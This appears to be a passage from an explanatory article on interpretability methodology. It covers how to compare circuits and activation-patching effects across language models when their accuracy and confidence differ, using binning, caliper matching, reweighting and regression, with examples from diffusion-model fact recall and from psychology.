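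When two models give the same wrong answer, the errors may have a common cause. Some pairs of models do this far more often than the earlier averages suggest. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed. If a task has only two candidate answers, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so the task cannot separate the two rows.

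To summarise how often two models fail in the same way, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, divide the number of matching wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. In the example this is 110/470, or 0.23. They then correct for chance. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong in 0.26 × 0.40 / (0.26 + 0.40 − 0.104) = 0.19 of those cases. If two wrong answers match 40% of the time, the expected score is 0.19 × 0.4, or about 0.075, and the corrected score is

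(0.234 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) = 0.17

where 0 means no more matching than chance. Tieman and Markou estimate the 40% separately for each question from the wrong answers of other models, because some wrong options attract nearly every model.

The table is informative only if each group has enough prompts. With the 70 prompts that only B gets right, an agreement of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With seven prompts, the margin would be about 37 points. Zhang and colleagues left out two MIB tasks because the models made only seven and five errors on the test prompts. For tasks that models find easy, researchers may have to generate many thousands of prompts to collect enough errors, as Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-2 small. They can then run the compute-intensive circuit tests on every error and a random sample of the right answers, and weight the results to restore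 the original proportions.

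## Can models be matched on confidence as well as on correctness?

A shared set can include prompts on which one model is nearly certain of the right answer and another barely prefers it. This difference in confidence can make identical mechanisms look different.

The invented example below has only two possible answers. In both models, restoring head X closes half of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs, and restoring head Y closes a quarter of it.

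| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, clean and corrupted | +6 and −6 | +1 and −1 |
| Effect of X and Y, measured in logits | 0.50 and 0.25 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| Effect of X and Y, measured in probability | 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.24 |

Measured in probability, X looks 11 times as important as Y in the confident model but only about twice as important in the unsure one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that probability is exponential in the logits, which makes patching plots look too sharp.

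Studies of factual recall often measure effects as changes in probability. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports that corrupting the subject of a sentence lowered the right answer's probability in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average, and that restoring the best single hidden state brought back 8.7 points. When a model is less confident in the right answer, that probability has less room to fall, so researchers cannot compare such figures directly between models.

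### Where four models recall facts

Park and Jo deal with both problems in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They compared the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with the left-to-right model LLaMA-3-8B, and the diffusion model Dream-7B with the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B. The models in each pair have the same depth and a similar number of parameters, and Dream started from Qwen's weights.

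All four models read the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues had used. Park and Jo kept a fact for a model if the first token it produced was the complete right answer, so the retained sets differ. They then added noise to the subject, restored clean activations at one position at a time, and calculated for each fact

recovery = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

where P is the probability of the right answer. In all four models, average recovery had an early peak at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers. The peak was lower in the diffusion models.

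Confidence could have explained this. LLaMA gave the right answer a probability of 0.71 on average and LLaDA only 0.54, and in every model the peak was higher for the most confident third of facts than for the least confident third. Park and Jo therefore sorted the facts into nine bins by P clean and compared the models within each bin. They left out facts below 0.1, where the ratio becomes unstable. The table gives the peak recovery in percent, with the number of facts in brackets:

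| P clean | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71 (36) | 21 (53) | 84 (53) | 34 (109) |
| 0.2–0.3 | 45 (32) | 18 (59) | 65 (124) | 28 (89) |
| 0.3–0.4 | 71 (62) | 16 (52) | 76 (93) | 34 (76) |
| 0.4–0.5 | 78 (73) | 14 (66) | 77 (100) | 35 (66) |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76 (77) | 19 (62) | 66 (89) | 41 (79) |
| 0.6–0.7 | 59 (76) | 23 (71) | 74 (82) | 45 (55) |
| 0.7–0.8 | 68 (76) | 20 (57) | 74 (49) | 46 (52) |
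| 0.8–0.9 | 66 (120) | 38 (72) | 85 (50) | 49 (58) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86 (283) | 49 (56) | 93 (36) | 67 (37) |

The diffusion model has the lower peak in every bin. Weighting the bins by each model's own number of facts gives an average peak of 74 for LLaMA and 24 for LLaDA, a gap of 50 points. The gap would be 42 if both models had LLaMA's mix of confidence levels and 44 if both had LLaDA's. By this rough estimate from the table, confidence accounts for only 11–15% of the gap. For Qwen and Dream, it accounts for none, because the same adjustment slightly raises the gap from 35 to 36 or 37.

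Two models can have different facts in the same confidence bin. LLaMA has 283 facts in the top bin and LLaDA has 56, so at least 227 of LLaMA's are missing from LLaDA's. Since every model was given the same list, Park and Jo could check whether this affects the comparison by keeping only the facts that fall in the same bin for both models of a pair. The top bin is also the least well matched on confidence. Its average probabilities are 0.961 for LLaMA and 0.927 for LLaDA, or odds of about 25 to 1 and 13 to 1.

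The 0.1 cut-off does not guarantee a stable ratio either, because the noise may barely lower even a high probability, which leaves a small denominator. To avoid this when comparing models, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average effect by the average gap.

Park and Jo conclude that the weaker peak is intrinsic to the diffusion models, whose recall is spread over more layers and positions. Their results make confidence an unlikely explanation, but the height of the peak also depends on how the experiment is done. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, masked the subject instead of adding noise and restored all of its tokens together. In LLaDA, restoring the first nine layers recovered 94% of the lost probability, although no single perceptron layer recovered more than about 3%. This fits spread-out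 recall, but they tested no left-to-right model, so it remains unclear how large the gap between the two kinds of model would be with their method.

Comparing peak heights also makes sense only if the peaks are in the same place. In three other pairs that Park and Jo tested, the diffusion model DiffuGPT-m peaked at the first token of the subject instead of the last, so measuring it at the last subject token would understate its peak.

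### Binning and pairing

To bin prompts, researchers choose a measure of confidence, fix the boundaries before looking at the effects, and sort each model's prompts by that model's own confidence. They then compare the models within each bin and report the number of prompts in each. Narrower bins match confidence more closely but contain fewer prompts. Making all the bins the same size does not solve this problem. *Generalized coarsened confounding for causal effects* notes that equal sizes did not guarantee stable estimates in earlier simulations.

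Researchers can also pair prompts one to one, as Zhang and colleagues did within a single model. To compare models A and B, they would pair each prompt in A's retained set with an unused prompt of the same type in B's, provided the logit differences are close enough. Medical statisticians call the largest allowed difference a caliper.

The order of pairing can change the result. Suppose model A has prompts with logit differences of 2.0 and 2.4, model B has prompts with 2.3 and 2.8, the caliper is 0.5, and researchers always take the closest match. If they start with A's 2.0, they pair it with 2.3 and then pair 2.4 with 2.8. If they start with 2.4, they pair it with 2.3, and 2.0 goes unmatched because its difference from 2.8 exceeds the caliper. Maruo, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores*, warn that a random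 order lets analysts pick the result they prefer. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the order in advance, or by repeating the analysis with many orders and reporting the range.

With a shared set of prompts, the order doesn't matter, because each prompt can be paired with itself. Researchers keep a prompt only if the two models' logit differences on it are close. This holds both wording and confidence constant, but it may leave very few prompts if one model is nearly always more confident.

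### Reweighting and regression

Reweighting keeps all the prompts but changes how much each one counts, so that both models have the same mix. In this invented example, the common mix gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight:

| Prompts | A: number and average effect | B: number and average effect | Weight per prompt, A | Weight per prompt, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, confident | 400, 0.7 | 200, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
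| Short, unsure | 100, 0.5 | 200, 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Long, confident | 200, 0.4 | 50, 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Long, unsure | 100, 0.2 | 150, 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

A group's weight is its share of the common mix divided by its share of the model's own prompts. Short, confident prompts make up 25% of the common mix and 50% of A's 800 prompts, so their weight is 25% / 50% = 0.5.

The unweighted average effect is 0.54 in A and 0.44 in B, a gap of 0.10. Weighting changes the averages to 0.45 and 0.40, so about half of the gap was a composition effect. The rest comes from the confident prompts, on which the effect is 0.1 lower in B.

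Unequal weights make the average noisier. If the effects vary equally within every group, the effective number of prompts is usually approximated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For B this is 600² / 825, or about 436 instead of 600, mainly because 50 prompts each count three times.

Regression uses the individual prompts and does not need confidence to be divided into bins:

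effect = b₀ + b₁ × model + b₂ × type + b₃ × confidence + error

If "model" is 0 for A and 1 for B, b₁ estimates the difference between the models on prompts of the same type and confidence. This version assumes that confidence changes the effect by the same amount in both models. That assumption appears not to hold in the diffusion study, where LLaDA's peak rises by 28 points from the lowest confidence bin to the highest and LLaMA's by only 15. Researchers can add a model × confidence term and report the gap between the models at several confidence levels. They should also allow for correlated errors when both models are tested on the same prompts.

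### Empty groups and different scales

None of these methods can provide evidence about a group in which one model has no prompts. If B had no long, confident prompts in the reweighting example, researchers would have to drop that row for both models. The gap would shrink to 0.03 and would no longer describe the whole task. A regression would still produce an estimate for the missing group, but only by assuming that the pattern in the other groups holds there too. Researchers can find such groups by counting each model's prompts in every group.

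The measure of confidence may also mean different things in different models. Suppose B is a copy of A with all its logits doubled. The two models always choose the same answers, but on four prompts A's logit differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, while B's are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Matching on the logit difference would pair A's second prompt with B's first, and A's fourth with B's second. Matching on each prompt's rank within its model would pair every prompt with itself here, but would also hide any real difference in overall confidence.

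Matching models on probability instead of logit difference does not remove the problem. With two possible answers, a logit difference of 2 gives the right one a probability of 88%, and doubling the difference to 4 raises that only to 98%. In the diffusion study, LLaMA's probability is for the next token and LLaDA's is for the first of eight masked positions, so a probability of 0.6 may not represent the same certainty in both models.

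### Confidence comes from the mechanism

A more basic objection is that confidence is partly produced by the components under study. Suppose a head contributes 2 logits to the right answer on average in model A and 1 in model B, while everything else contributes 1 in both. The average logit differences are then 3 and 2. If the contributions are independent and normally distributed, and the head accounts for a quarter of the variance in both models, its average contribution on prompts with a logit difference of L is

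A: 2 + 0.25 × (L − 3)

B: 1 + 0.25 × (L − 2)

The gap at any value of L is 0.75, although the true gap is 1. Matching on confidence removes a quarter of the real difference, and would remove all of it if the head accounted for all the variance.

Matching can also create a difference. If the head contributes 1 logit in both models, and everything else contributes 2 in A and 1 in B, the head will seem to contribute 0.25 logits less in A after matching.

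Epidemiologists call a related problem overadjustment bias. *Not always towards the null* describes how adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which an exposure affects an outcome, blocks part of the effect being measured. In the example with the heads, confidence comes after the head's contribution, whereas a mediator would come before it, but adjusting for confidence is still a mistake if the aim is to measure the total difference between the models.

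Measuring a model's confidence is not always a substitute for measuring its mechanism. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* used a regression to predict which sums Llama-3.1-8B would get right. A measure of circuit use improved the prediction even when the regression included two measures of confidence. The circuit measure accounted for 11.0% of the variance with English number words and 5.3% with Spanish ones, compared with 11.9% and 20.4% for the stronger confidence measure.

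Matching on confidence therefore suits a claim that two models differ for reasons other than confidence, as in the diffusion study, but not a claim about how much a head contributes overall. Researchers can report results with and without matching. They can also match on a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models being compared, such as sentence length, the number of page views for a fact's subject, or the accuracy of other models. The head cannot affect these measures, but matching on them will not make the models equally confident.

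### Response times and brain scans

Psychologists face a similar choice when they compare how quickly two groups solve problems and one group makes more mistakes. Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues (2025), in *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task*, compared patients with healthy people on a puzzle of moving coloured balls between rods. Stroke patients solved 49% of the problems in the fewest possible moves, compared with 58% for matched healthy people. The patients also spent a smaller share of their time planning before the first move (42% against 51%).

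Schumacher and colleagues' main analysis used every problem a person finished in time, including those that took too many moves. They repeated it on correct solutions only, and then on problems that both the patient and the matched healthy person had finished. The stroke patients planned less in all three analyses. The third analysis resembles a shared set, except that both people had to finish a problem but did not have to solve it correctly.

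Other psychologists model speed and accuracy together. In the diffusion decision model, which is unrelated to diffusion language models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes responses slower but more accurate. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, found that older adults set higher thresholds than younger adults and took longer over steps such as pressing a button. Response times alone would not have shown that older adults gathered evidence more slowly in perception and memory tasks, but faster when deciding whether a string of letters was a word.

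Brain researchers have also matched people on performance. *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents* compared brain activity in young people with and without Williams syndrome, a genetic condition. Those with the syndrome were less accurate on all four tasks, scoring 62% against 87% on a task based on Tetris. When the researchers compared only subgroups matched on accuracy, the map of group differences correlated at 0.77 to 0.90 with the original map. The differences were therefore in much the same places, but a correlation does not measure whether they were equally large.
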